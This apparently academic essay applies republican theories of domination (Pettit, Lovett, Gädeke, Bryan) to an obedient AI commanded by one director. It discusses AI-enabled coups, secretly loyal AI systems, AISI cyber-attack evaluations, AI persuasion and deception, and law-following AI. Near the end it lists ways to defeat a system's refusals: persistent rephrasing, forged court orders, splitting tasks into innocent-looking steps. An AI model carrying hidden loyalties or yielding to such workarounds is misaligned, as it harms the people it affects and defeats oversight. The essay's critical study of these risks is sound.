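Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) raise a similar worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. In their online summary, they point out that even dictators today rely on other people, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. They think AI could change this once it surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects most likely to try, and they think a coup could happen in established democracies.

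They name three things that would make such a coup more likely. One is a workforce of AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, which is close to an obedient AI with a single principal. Another is a hard-to-detect secret loyalty that someone has built into a system. The third is a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Secret loyalty makes it harder to tell who holds a power. Suppose a government's AI systems would obey one engineer who helped build them, but the government believes they obey the cabinet, and outsiders can't tell otherwise. The systems would act against someone if she told them to, so she passes the Can Do test. The cabinet ministers may fail it whenever she disagrees with them.

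Davidson and colleagues are concerned with the risk that somebody might seize power, and they could count it as a success if nobody ever did. Republican theorists object even to a head of state commanding a loyal AI workforce that could replace the army and the civil service, because citizens are in that person's power as soon as the workforce is ready, even if no coup takes place.

The AI company Anthropic has tried to keep something like the old check of human refusal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its model Claude to have. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break antitrust law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*,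 an essay in the *California Law Review*, singles out this passage as striking.

The comparison fits the Can Do test well because a soldier who won't fire is one of the people who can make a ruler fail it. If an AI system replaces the soldier, the ruler no longer faces that obstacle unless the system will also refuse. A model that reliably behaved as Anthropic hopes wouldn't be an obedient AI. But its refusals might not make anyone free, since they would depend on how its developer trained it.

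### Whether the reply to Simpson still works

Lovett and Pettit's reply works as well as it did before for strangers in a café, who still can't read one another's minds and so don't dominate the next person who walks in. But its conditions apply to people who need one another, and someone with a capable obedient AI doesn't need anyone. The reply therefore doesn't cover a single director who has such a system.

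The problem gets worse for republicans if these systems become common. Suppose thousands of people each had one that could ruin a neighbour's life, and no law effectively stopped them. Each would pass the original Can Do test alone. Nearly everyone would then live at the mercy of others, as Simpson claimed, and this conclusion wouldn't depend on his controversial view that unformed groups have powers. Republicans couldn't reply that the owners would have trouble cooperating, because each could act alone. They would have to say what they already say about fists and guns, that the law must protect people from those who have them. This is harder when the weapon works instantly and from a distance.

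Simpson briefly considered whether something other than people's wills could protect us from one another. He thought social norms weren't enough, because people have to enforce them, but that machines might one day do better. An obedient AI can't provide this kind of protection, because it guards a resident's bank account only as long as the person it obeys wants it to.

AI could also weaken the reply by helping collaborators find one another, without replacing any of them. The jogger is safe from her neighbours partly because a would-be attacker takes a risk by revealing what he wants. A system that took confidential requests, and told two people about each other only if both wanted to attack the same woman, would remove that risk. If it also suggested a time and place, it would meet both of Lovett and Pettit's conditions. Once her neighbours were using such a system and knew how it worked,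 any two of them would be a capable team. Lovett and Pettit say that governments can reduce domination by raising the barriers to this kind of cooperation. But their argument that random neighbours don't dominate the jogger relies on those barriers remaining in place.

The hardest case is one in between, where a ruler still has human officials but could replace them. Suppose again that he needs ten officials, but can now replace anyone who refuses with one new person, who would also comply with probability 0.7. His chance of filling all ten posts with willing people rises from 3% to about 39%. If he can try a third person for each post, it rises to about 76%. Rulers have always been able to replace some officials who refuse, but finding new people takes time, and each new person might refuse or leak. With an obedient AI ready for each post, the ruler is certain to fill them all at the first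 attempt.

If the AI is ready and the ruler can hand the work over to it by his own order, he passes the Can Do test now, even if all ten officials would refuse. The officials may sincerely believe that they would stand in his way. A government could therefore lose the check that its officials provide before it has dismissed any of them. If the ruler would first need engineers to build the system, or a minister to approve its access to the banks, he doesn't have the power yet. The residents face a risk that he will get it, which in Pettit's terms is a possibility *that* someone will dominate them.

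The director still depends on technicians to keep the computers running, other firms to supply the chips, and power stations to provide the electricity. If all these people stopped work, the system would stop too. In the sixteenth century, Étienne de La Boétie similarly argued that a despot's subjects could bring him down because he depends on their taxes and obedience. Pettit replies that people can support a regime together without being able to stop supporting it together. Each pays taxes because the others do, but they may have no shared plan for stopping and no reason to expect the others to stop.

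The same is true of the technicians. Their ordinary work keeps the system running, and when we apply the Can Do test, we assume that they continue it. They could prevent the director from cutting a resident off only if they knew about the instruction in time and could count on one another to act, and the system might carry it out within seconds. A technician who can shut the system down afterwards may shorten the harm, but she protects the resident as a reluctant official once did only if the system can't act on the director's instruction until she agrees.

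## What the AI must be able to do and the principal must know

So far, the director's system can reach every resident's bank and phone company, it never fails, and the director knows exactly what it can do. A real system could fall short on any of these points, and some shortfalls would mean the director does not yet have power over anyone.

Pettit argues in his 2026 paper that domination requires the capacity to be ready for use and its holder to know about it. If either condition fails, the residents face only a risk that the director will come to dominate them.

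### A system with no connection to the outside

Suppose the system has the same abilities as in the original story, but it runs on computers with no link to any bank, phone company or records office. Whether the director has power over the residents then depends on who can connect the system to those institutions.

If the director only has to plug in a cable or type a password, the power is ready, just as a slave's master had ready power even when he had to get up and cross the lawn to use it. If the system needs the banks to let it in and they would refuse, the director can't cut anyone off, because the Can Do test holds the banks' refusal fixed.

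But a refusal protects the residents only if the system can't get past it. A system that could break into a bank's network over the internet wouldn't need the bank's permission, and the director could buy an internet connection in an afternoon. Isolation also doesn't stop the director from reading what the system writes. If the system can forge a court order that would fool the bank's staff, the director can mail it to them and get an account frozen. So isolation leaves the director without the power only if somebody else controls the connection and the director can't get around that person.

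### A system that needs six more months of training

Suppose the system has its connections but needs six more months of training to be good enough. The delay alone doesn't settle whether its principal already has power over others. A landlord who can evict a tenant on six months' notice has power over her today, because once he decides, nothing else has to go right for the eviction to happen.

The training may fail or produce a weaker system than the engineers hoped for, and six months gives a government time to pass a law. Today the director can only try to become able to cut people off. The director doesn't have that power yet, just as a ruler doesn't if he still needs engineers to build his system. If training were as certain and automatic as a notice period, the director would be like the landlord, and would already have power over what the residents can do next spring.

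The director could still use an unfinished system to dominate people now through threats, because a threat works if people believe it. If the residents expect the system to work by spring, the director can warn them today that critics of the firm will lose their bank accounts then, and some will keep quiet. Pettit quotes Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power", which would apply here even if training were secretly going badly.

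### A system that succeeds three times in ten

A fully trained and connected system might still fail often, succeeding in, say, three attempts out of ten. Pettit comes closest to giving a standard when he explains what makes something an agent, where he says that an agent's control over an outcome must be "generally reliable but need not always be successful". Three in ten isn't generally reliable, so it looks as if the director can't cut people off at will.

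That conclusion is too quick, because the same success rate can come from different patterns of failure. If attempts on a resident's account are independent and the director can keep trying, the chance of at least one success is 83% after five attempts and 97% after ten. If the bank notices the first failure and fixes the weakness, the director gets only one try. Or the system might always work against banks with old software, which serve three residents in ten, and never against the others. The director would then have complete power over three million people and none over the other seven million.

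Even with a single try, the director can also interfere reliably by making an option riskier. On Pettit's account, one way to replace an option is to raise the probability that choosing it will bring a penalty. Suppose the director orders the system to attack the account of anyone who criticises the firm. Any resident who criticises it would now face a 30% chance of losing their account. So the director dominates the residents, though less than if the system always worked.

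Likewise, the ruler with ten undecided officials can choose to expose a resident to a 3% chance of being cut off. At some point such a risk becomes too small to matter, and Pettit allows that people may not need protection against relatively trivial penalties.

### A director who doesn't know what the system can do

Finally, suppose the system is connected, trained and reliable, but the director thinks it only does the firm's bookkeeping. According to Pettit, this director has a *material power* to interfere, meaning the resources to do it, but doesn't yet have a power of interference. Gädeke gives the example of a visitor to a park who doesn't know there is a gun in his bag. If he wanted to shoot someone, he wouldn't think of looking in the bag, so his ignorance would stop him, much as a deep-seated neurosis might.

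Kolodny has two replies to this, which Pettit reports in a note. One is that ignorance is hardly an external constraint, so it shouldn't satisfy republicans. The other is that a material power is likely to be discovered. Pettit dismisses the first as irrelevant and readily accepts the second, which he thinks shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists.

Pettit's answer is consistent and fits the case of the gun in the bag. It fits an AI system less well, because people can instruct such a system in ordinary language without knowing what it can do. A director who wanted to silence a critic might ask the system whether it could help, and an obedient system would say yes and then carry out the order. This director passes the Can Do test, since deciding to interfere would be enough. On Pettit's wording, however, the director has no power until the system answers,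 so the critic's freedom depends on the director not having asked yet. Republicans object to this kind of dependence on someone else's will.

A director should therefore count as dominating others if they would ask the AI as soon as they wanted to interfere, but not yet if they would never think of asking. Pettit could accept this by counting people as aware of a power if they would easily discover it by trying. He could still say that random neighbours don't dominate the jogger, because looking for a partner is risky and may fail, while asking one's own system is easy and safe.

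Even if the director would never ask about the system's abilities, the residents are poorly protected, because an engineer might mention those abilities over lunch and immediately put the residents in the director's power. Oddly, this means that someone who warns the director about the system, even with the best intentions, brings about the domination. A republican can accept this and conclude that whoever discovers such an ability should make sure there is a check on the director before the director hears of it.

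### Removing options: attacks on computer networks

A director who already has a connection to the banks doesn't need a very intelligent system, because ordinary software can freeze an account. Lazar (2024) similarly argues in *Automatic Authorities* that many of the same ethical and political issues arise whether a program uses neural networks or old-fashioned rules. Evidence about the most capable AI matters more for a principal who has no connection and wants to force one, and for kinds of interference that take skill, such as deception.

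The best evidence on whether an AI can remove people's options comes from simulated attacks on computer networks, since someone who takes over a company's network can usually shut its customers out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the simulation in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

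A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck, although the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A principal's system could therefore become capable through an update that outsiders never hear about. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length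 would grow about 2.4 times in the six months that the undertrained system needs, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend.

AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap. A principal with a bigger budget could already have a more capable system than the test showed, without more training, and might not know it.

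The biggest gap between these tests and the director's case is that the models started with access to the network. They also faced no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The simulations AISI described in July still lacked these defences.

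Newer models seem to do better against real defences. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) that "with the right tools and access" the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found more limited abilities. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but didn't successfully attack fully hardened ones. It scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), against 51% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If banks' defences vary in the same way, a principal with no access to the banks who commanded such a system would have power over customers of the weaker banks and perhaps nobody else.

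Tests on simulated networks can also mislead. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that they give only a limited understanding of real-world use. In a more realistic trial, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, but they didn't have to break in because the system was their own.

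None of these tests measures a principal's power over a particular person, which depends on more than the model's score. An attack on a bank could lock a customer out for an hour or for months, depending on how quickly the bank can restore its systems, and a customer with a second account loses less.

### Replacing options: penalties and surveillance

The best evidence on replacing options with worse ones comes from systems already in use. Lazar mentions smart contracts, which are programs that automatically carry out a penalty clause when one side breaks an agreement, and automated decisions about loans and insurance prices. He also describes software that scans employees' messages for breaches of company rules. Surveillance matters because a principal who wants to punish a choice first has to find out who made it. Lazar points out that this used to take a lot of expensive human labour,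 but automated surveillance doesn't.

These examples show what AI can do for a principal who already has access through a contract, a job or the law. They don't include success rates, so we can't judge from them how reliably a principal could, for example, detect and punish criticism of a firm among ten million people. The network attacks are relevant too, because anyone who can cut off a service can also offer to restore it on conditions.

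### Misrepresenting options: persuasion and deception

The strongest evidence on AI's ability to change what people believe comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

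AI moved people by about 14 points on average in the first two experiments. Elite debaters, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare, moved people by 8.3 points, and random members of the public moved them by 4.7. None of the 275 people who argued against the AI in those experiments did better than its average. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, which suggests that the advantage came from the amount of information the AI could produce. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

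On the republican view, giving people accurate reasons to change their minds doesn't interfere with them, but misrepresenting their options does. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, not by deceiving, but their results suggest that deception could work. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. A principal who told an obedient system to mislead people might therefore succeed without those people noticing.

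This still falls well short of controlling what a particular person thinks. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 52% still didn't support it after talking to the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations in the first three experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. The director can't count on every resident to agree to such a conversation, although a director who controls their phones could reach them more easily than most persuaders can.

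A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter's views by a fraction of a per cent. That person would have hardly any power over any one voter, but could decide who wins the election.

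## Who is dominated, and by whom

In *Backwards into the Future* (2002), Gerald Gaus imagines a former Soviet general who keeps a battery of nuclear missiles in Ukraine through the 1990s as a hobby, never fires one, and gives them up at the end of the decade. Gaus grants that he would have been a little less secure in the 1990s than he thought. On Pettit's theory, Gaus would also have been less free, because the general could have interfered with his choices at will, and he would have become freer the day the general gave up the missiles. Gaus finds this hard to believe, since he had no dealings with the general, had never heard of him, and had never lost an option because of him.

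Many of the director's ten million residents are in much the same position, because the director has never cut anyone off and some of them don't know the system exists. If Gaus is right about the general, the director may dominate only some of the people within the system's reach.

### Whether the victims must know

Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon can agree with Gaus about the general without giving up the idea of domination. Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), defines domination as dependence on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power. According to Bryan's *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021), both think a power takes away freedom only where people have to take its holder into account when they decide what to do. On this view, the general dominated nobody in Chicago, because people there didn't take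 him into account in their decisions.

This condition captures a good deal of what people hate about living under someone's power, such as watching what they say and trying to guess the other person's mood. Someone who has never heard of the powerful person does none of this. Lovett also required that the relationship be hard to leave, because a worker who could easily find an equally good job doesn't depend much on her boss. McCammon wanted to avoid what he calls "cheap domination", or counting trivial powers as domination, so he looked for power strong enough to leave someone worse off for refusing than for cooperating.

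Bryan rejects the condition because he thinks being on one's guard is a common symptom of domination but not part of what domination is. People would have reason to adjust their behaviour to the general if they found out about him, but he could interfere with them either way.

The director's case suggests another problem, because the director can meet the condition at any moment. Suppose a resident who has never heard of the director gets a message telling her to stop criticising the firm or lose her bank account. From then on she has to take the director into account, and the director needed nobody's help to bring this about. Lovett and McCammon would have to say that the director had no power over her until the message was sent, and gained it by sending the message. They could reply that she was only at risk of domination before then. But that risk depended only on the director's will,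 and being exposed to another person's will is what republicans mean by domination.

Pettit thinks people can be dominated by a power they don't know about, though its holder must know about it. In his view, if someone learns afterwards that another person could for a time have interfered with her basic liberties, she will recognise that she was badly placed without realising it.

Pettit also has an answer to Gaus's complaint about freedom increasing unnoticed. He compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune to a disease even if she has never heard of them. Suppose a government quietly repealed a law that let it lock people up without trial. It doesn't seem absurd to say that this would make citizens freer even if they had never heard of the law.

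Gaus can still say that "less safe" describes him better than "less free". But part of our reaction to the general may come from the fact that a nuclear missile kills obedient people along with disobedient ones. The general could use it to extort a government, but it is poorly suited to making any one person do anything. The director can punish one resident and spare her neighbour, and so could control what individual people do. Someone can therefore share Gaus's reaction to the general and still think that the director's residents are unfree.

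### What a remote threat tells us about institutions

Bryan accepts the conclusion that Gaus finds hard to believe, that the general threatens the freedom of everyone he could hit, since only his own lack of interest in war holds him back. But Bryan doesn't count every remote danger. An earthquake doesn't count because nobody intends it, and neither does a danger that could arise only if human psychology or the laws of nature were very different. The threat must also bear on people's standing as citizens, which has much the same effect as Pettit's focus on basic liberties.

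Bryan treats a remote threat as a sign that institutions are faulty. A private person could keep nuclear missiles only if governments regulated weapons badly and failed to enforce their own laws. His remedies include tracking decommissioned weapons, cooperation between states, early warning and missile defence. He points out that people in countries with good defences might not be under the general's power, while people in other countries are.

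In the director's case, this approach shifts attention to what went wrong beforehand. Perhaps the banks gave the firm more access than it needed, or nobody required the phone company to keep a way of restoring service that the firm couldn't block. These failures need not involve anyone acting wickedly. Pettit similarly says that victims of domination always have a complaint, but sometimes only against a bystander, such as the state, that could put things right.

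Paul Sagar argues that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference takes away freedom, then the oil cartel OPEC makes people all over the world unfree, because it could sharply raise its prices. He thinks this makes the republican theory implausible. Bryan accepts this implication. He replies that OPEC does have such power, as do Google and other multinational companies, and that republicans should want to change the world economy. But if nearly everyone is already unfree, it is less informative to say that the director's residents are unfree too. Republicans would have to say how much worse the director's power is. One large difference is that OPEC can't easily deny petrol to a particular driver who has criticised it, whereas the director can do something like this to any resident.

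Bryan also admits that his remedies could reduce people's control over their lives. International rules strict enough to remove most remote threats would leave each country's citizens with fewer questions to decide for themselves.

### Whether a passing power counts

Gädeke asks about a mugger who has power over someone in a park for a few minutes, whereas the general held his missiles for years. If the mugger's capacity to shoot is enough for domination, he seems to dominate everyone in the park, including a sunbathing man who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he points the gun at, then domination depends on what he does and is no longer different from interference. Pettit narrows the first answer by saying that the mugger doesn't dominate people he hasn't seen, but Gädeke thinks this doesn't solve the problem.

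Her solution is that a power dominates only if social norms and practices support it. In a sexist society where people tolerate the mugging of women and the police ignore it, a man who mugs women can count on getting away with it, whoever is nearby. He dominates the women he notices but not the men, because the police would arrest him for robbing a man. In a society that pursues all muggers equally, a mugger who hasn't been caught yet is dangerous but dominates nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. He has power over the slaveholder for the moment, but it would be strange to call him the dominator.

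Pettit disagrees. In a note to his 2026 paper, he says that someone with little power in general can still dominate others by taking advantage of a passing opportunity, as a mugger does.

Pettit's view fits the victim's situation better, because she is entirely at someone's mercy even if the police would probably catch him next week. Gädeke's best argument is that no law can remove every criminal's chance to strike, so if passing powers count as domination, a good society can only make domination unlikely. Non-domination then starts to look like a low probability of interference, which republicans insist it is not. Pettit can reply that people need adequate rather than complete security, but he then has to explain how much is adequate without appealing to probabilities.

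Gädeke also worries that counting passing powers as domination hides injustice. In a racist society, a white man who mugs a black woman and a black woman who mugs a white man would count as dominating their victims in the same way. Governments might conclude that they only need to punish individual wrongdoers. This is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of power, but we could do so by calling one kind of domination worse than the other.

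The dispute matters for anyone who briefly controls the director's system. Suppose a cleaner who knows what the system can do finds the director's computer unlocked. For ten minutes she could cut off anyone she liked, so Pettit would have to say that she dominates ten million people for ten minutes. He can add that the degree of domination is low, since it rests on a lucky opportunity. On Gädeke's account she dominates nobody, as long as the police would reliably catch her and the courts would punish her.

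The director's own power is lasting and doesn't depend on a lucky moment, and no law prevents its use. But Gädeke might not call it domination, because her examples involve norms that mark some people as vulnerable, and the residents are marked out only by being within the system's reach. However, she argues that where there is no effective law, the lack of institutions itself systematically favours whoever is strongest, and she counts this as a social structure. She also thinks that no human being could gain lasting power over others unless other people at least tacitly allowed it by failing to restrain that person. On this reading, the director dominates the residents, and the legislators and banks that left the director unrestrained share responsibility.

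A sufficiently capable AI would make this last claim doubtful. Gädeke sets aside beings such as a god or an alien, whose power might be so great that no human could control it and who would need nobody's support. An obedient system that could defeat the police and the courts would give one human that kind of power. Legislators wouldn't be allowing this power, because they couldn't stop it. If domination always needed the support of other people's norms and practices, the director would stop dominating the residents just when they became unable to resist. Gädeke can avoid this result by extending what she says about places without law, since a director whom no institution can restrain has in effect put everyone else in such a place.

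### Five people in the director's world

Pettit requires the holder of a dominating power to know about it. A mugger doesn't dominate people he hasn't seen, but the director can use the system against residents without having heard of them. For example, the director could tell it to cut off everybody who complained about the firm last month, and it would find them. The director knows that this would work on anyone with an account, so on Pettit's view the director dominates all ten million residents.

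We can now compare the theories by applying them to five people:

- a resident who has read about the system in a newspaper
- a resident who has never heard of it
- a foreigner who has never heard of it either, but whose savings are in a bank that the system can reach
- an engineer who keeps the system running but can't give it orders
- a woman who banks, phones and keeps her records entirely through institutions that the system can't reach, so that the worst the director could do is delete her account with an online game.

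| Does the director dominate… | Pettit | Lovett (2010) and McCammon | Bryan | Gädeke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the resident who knows? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a lack of effective law counts as a social structure |
| the resident who doesn't know? | Yes | Not until she finds out | Yes | The same as for the resident who knows |
| the foreigner? | Yes | Not until she finds out | Yes | Depends on whether anyone would hold the director to account for harming her |
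| the engineer? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same as for the residents, and she also helps to sustain the power |
| the woman out of reach? | Not as a person | No | No | No |

The resident who knows about the director's power is the clearest case of domination. She has to think about the director whenever she considers criticising the firm. She can't leave the relationship without giving up her bank and phone, which would be worse for her than keeping quiet. Lovett and McCammon therefore agree with Pettit that she is dominated, even though the director has never contacted her.

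The foreigner is as exposed as the resident who doesn't know, but fewer people can help her. Her own government may have no authority over the director, and the director's government may not think it owes her anything. This supports Bryan's claim that people in one country can be secure only with effective rules between countries. On Gädeke's account, her position could be worse than the residents'. If the director's country punished attacks on residents but ignored attacks on foreigners, its law would mark her as someone the director could harm without consequences, much as the sexist society marks women.

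The engineer knows more about the danger than anyone else. She can quit her job, but her bank account would still be within reach. Gädeke, borrowing a term from Thomas Wartenberg, would call her a "peripheral agent", someone who doesn't dominate anyone herself but whose ordinary activity helps keep a dominator in power. Bank staff who maintain the connection would be peripheral agents too. Gädeke notes that the same person can play several of these roles, so the engineer can help sustain a power that also dominates her.

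On Pettit's view, the director does have power over one choice the woman out of reach can make, whether to play the game. But Pettit distinguishes dominating a choice, which may always be bad to some extent, from dominating a person, which requires a threat to basic liberties. Bryan warns that control over trivial choices often brings control over important ones, so the woman would have reason to be careful if the firm later bought her bank.

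It also matters why the system can't reach her. Suppose she used to have an account at one of the banks the system can reach, and closed it because she was afraid of the director. According to Gädeke, Pettit holds that a villain doesn't dominate someone he hasn't noticed, even if she escaped his notice only by hiding. This seems to let people free themselves by hiding, although republicans deny that a slave can free himself by flattery. But managing her money is one of her basic liberties, and if she opened an account again, the director could close it. She has escaped threats to the account only by giving it up, so she is no freer than the resident who knows.

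### When the principal is an organisation

The director commands the system alone, but its principal could also be a company or a ministry. Republicans hold that organised groups can dominate. In his 2026 paper, Pettit describes a town council that judges each situation as it comes and decides how to respond, and a team of lifeguards who carry out ready-made plans for a few kinds of emergency. On his view both groups are agents, and the council would dominate the people of one neighbourhood if it had the power to discriminate against them. The lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

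Suppose a company's board has nine members, and the system obeys any order that five of them vote for. On the Can Do test, a member has power over a resident only if at least four of the others would vote with her. If all nine are decent people who would vote against cutting anyone off, no member has that power. The board as a whole still has it, because it has meetings, an agenda and a voting rule, and the system would cut someone off if the board decided to. The members' good character protects the residents only as a master's good character protects his slave. Simpson's three kind masters differ from the board because they have no settled way of making decisions together.

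So an organisation can dominate people even when nobody in it does. Kolodny can't describe the residents' complaint this way, because he thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a company. He would look for superiors among the people who make the company's decisions. When he discusses the state, he remarks that behind the robes and badges are other people, and that citizens can be subordinated to these officials. The residents can use the first approach to judge whether they are free, by looking at what the board could do, and Kolodny's to identify their superiors among its members.

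If the company lets its chief executive command the system alone, the chief executive dominates the residents as the director did. The board also dominates them if it can order the chief executive to act or appoint someone who will. In that case, replacing a ruthless chief executive with a kind one would leave the residents dominated by both the board and the new chief executive.

The company's rules may also differ from what the system accepts. Suppose the rules say that only the chief executive may give orders, but the system obeys anyone who logs in with a password that 200 employees have. Any of them who knows what the system can do could cut a resident off, and so passes the Can Do test. A human clerk might ask who had approved a strange order from a junior colleague, but an obedient AI will check only if someone has set it up to do so. To find out who dominates them, the residents would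 therefore need a list of who can log in, because the organisation chart could mislead them. The threat of dismissal might discourage some employees, but it wouldn't protect a resident from one who was about to leave anyway.

The same applies to a ministry. Voters and courts might control its decisions well enough that it doesn't dominate citizens, but citizens could still be in the power of an official who can log in at night and give an order the ministry never approved. In Roman terms, they would have escaped imperium but fallen under dominium, the power of a private person, inside the government that was supposed to protect them from it.

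Suppose the only person who can command the system dies, and nobody can give it orders until a court appoints a successor. On Pettit's view, nobody dominates the residents in the meantime, although the residents face a high risk that somebody soon will. Gädeke argues that people can suffer *systemic* domination even when no particular person has power over them, because norms and practices still deny them equal standing. If Gädeke counts the lack of any law against using the system as part of those norms and practices, the residents remain dominated throughout. Gädeke would say that the successor, once appointed, dominates the residents simply by holding the position, whether the successor enjoys it or regrets it. Pettit would agree, provided the successor knows what the system can do.

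### Whether the AI itself could be a victim

The director also has power over the AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody disputes that only agents can be dominated, so the AI could be dominated only if it is an agent with choices of its own. Whether it could dominate others is a separate question, which depends on whether it can act against its orders. Pettit assumes in his 2026 paper that domination matters only when it affects natural persons, and Gädeke thinks of status as a practice between humans, but neither is arguing about AI there. Whether the director's power over the AI is objectionable depends mostly on whether the AI has moral status, meaning that what happens to it matters for its own sake. If it doesn't, the director's complete control over it is no more objectionable than an owner's control over a car. If it does, the director may be able to retrain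 or delete it at will, which is a more complete power than any Roman master had over a slave. The AI's willingness to obey wouldn't make this power acceptable, since republicans don't think a contented slave is free. But a slave could at least have wanted something his master would refuse, whereas an AI's makers may have trained it never to want such a thing. A republican who thinks the AI has moral status would then have to decide whether it is free because nothing frustrates its wishes, or unfree because someone else chose them.

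## If the AI can refuse orders

The director can cut people off only because the system obeys every command. Suppose its makers had trained it to refuse to cut off anyone who had done nothing wrong. If the director ordered it to cut off such a resident, she would keep her bank account, just as she would if a ruler's officials had all refused. Whether this makes her free depends on what sort of check a refusal is, and on who could make the system stop refusing.

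### What counts as a check

Pettit doesn't accept a powerful person's principles as a check on their power. In a 2012 passage that Simpson quotes, he imagines deciding that it would be wrong to interfere with someone. He might still come to want to interfere, out of weakness or malice, so only "external checks" could contain his domination. Such checks can remove the option of interfering, replace it with a worse one, or put it "cognitively off the menu", so that he doesn't consider it.

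Pettit's exception for inner constraints that disable a person, which Simpson traces to Pettit's *Republican Liberty* (2008), also covers phobias. If a man freezes whenever he climbs a ladder, his fear stops him from breaking into an upstairs flat even if he decides to do it. A man who stays off the ladder because he thinks burglary is wrong would only have to change his mind to break in.

An AI's refusal is an external check on its director's power, but it can be an internal check on the AI's own. The Can Do test holds fixed the will of everyone but the director, including the AI, so if the AI would refuse, the director can't cut anyone off. A refusal removes that option, whereas a legal fine would only make it more expensive. An AI that wouldn't tell the director what it could do to a critic might keep the director from considering the option. But if the AI is an agent that could decide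 to cut people off itself, its refusal is only good will, unless something makes it unable to act otherwise.

Lovett and Pettit also hold that a check should make non-interference as probable as possible in each situation where the powerful party might want to interfere, however unlikely that situation is. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that the director wants to cut off a certain resident. The system refuses 99 first requests out of 100, but if the director keeps rephrasing the order, it gives way 60% of the time. The resident's yearly risk of being cut off by a persistent director is then 6 in 10,000. Carter and Kramer would look at that yearly risk, while Lovett and Pettit would look at the 60% chance that the system gives way once the director persists. So a developer who tests refusals mostly with half-hearted requests learns little about whether they protect anyone from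 domination.

### A system that its principal can retrain

In *Law-Following AI*, the best-developed proposal for AI that refuses orders, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and they worry that a government staffed by henchmen would become tyrannical more easily than one staffed by people, who sometimes refuse unlawful orders. Courts often can't make up for the loss of those refusals, because legal immunities protect officials and the state.

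Older proposals of this kind had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since current systems can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could track changes in the law and ask lawyers about hard cases. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025), adds that before governments give agents any power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

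A law-following system would change nothing in the director's case as it stands, because no law stops the director from cutting people off. If the legislature forbade anyone to close a resident's account without a court order, the system would block the director's command before it did any harm, while a court could only punish the director afterwards. The law would therefore protect residents better with such a system than without it.

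But the director owns the system and can retrain it. If the director can do this alone and it is sure to work, the director still dominates the residents, as a landlord dominates a tenant he can evict on six months' notice. The delay helps a resident only if somebody notices the retraining and warns her. If the director needs engineers who would refuse, the director lacks the power, though the residents then owe their safety more to the engineers than to the system's respect for the law.

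O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI agents be designed to follow the law, which would presumably make it illegal to train this out of them. That would help, but someone would have to enforce the requirement against the director.

The director might not need to retrain the system. A forged court order could mislead it into treating the closure of the account as lawful. The director could also split the job into steps that each look innocent, or use a different system that would carry out unlawful orders. The refusal removes the director's power only if it withstands all of these methods and the director has no easy substitute.

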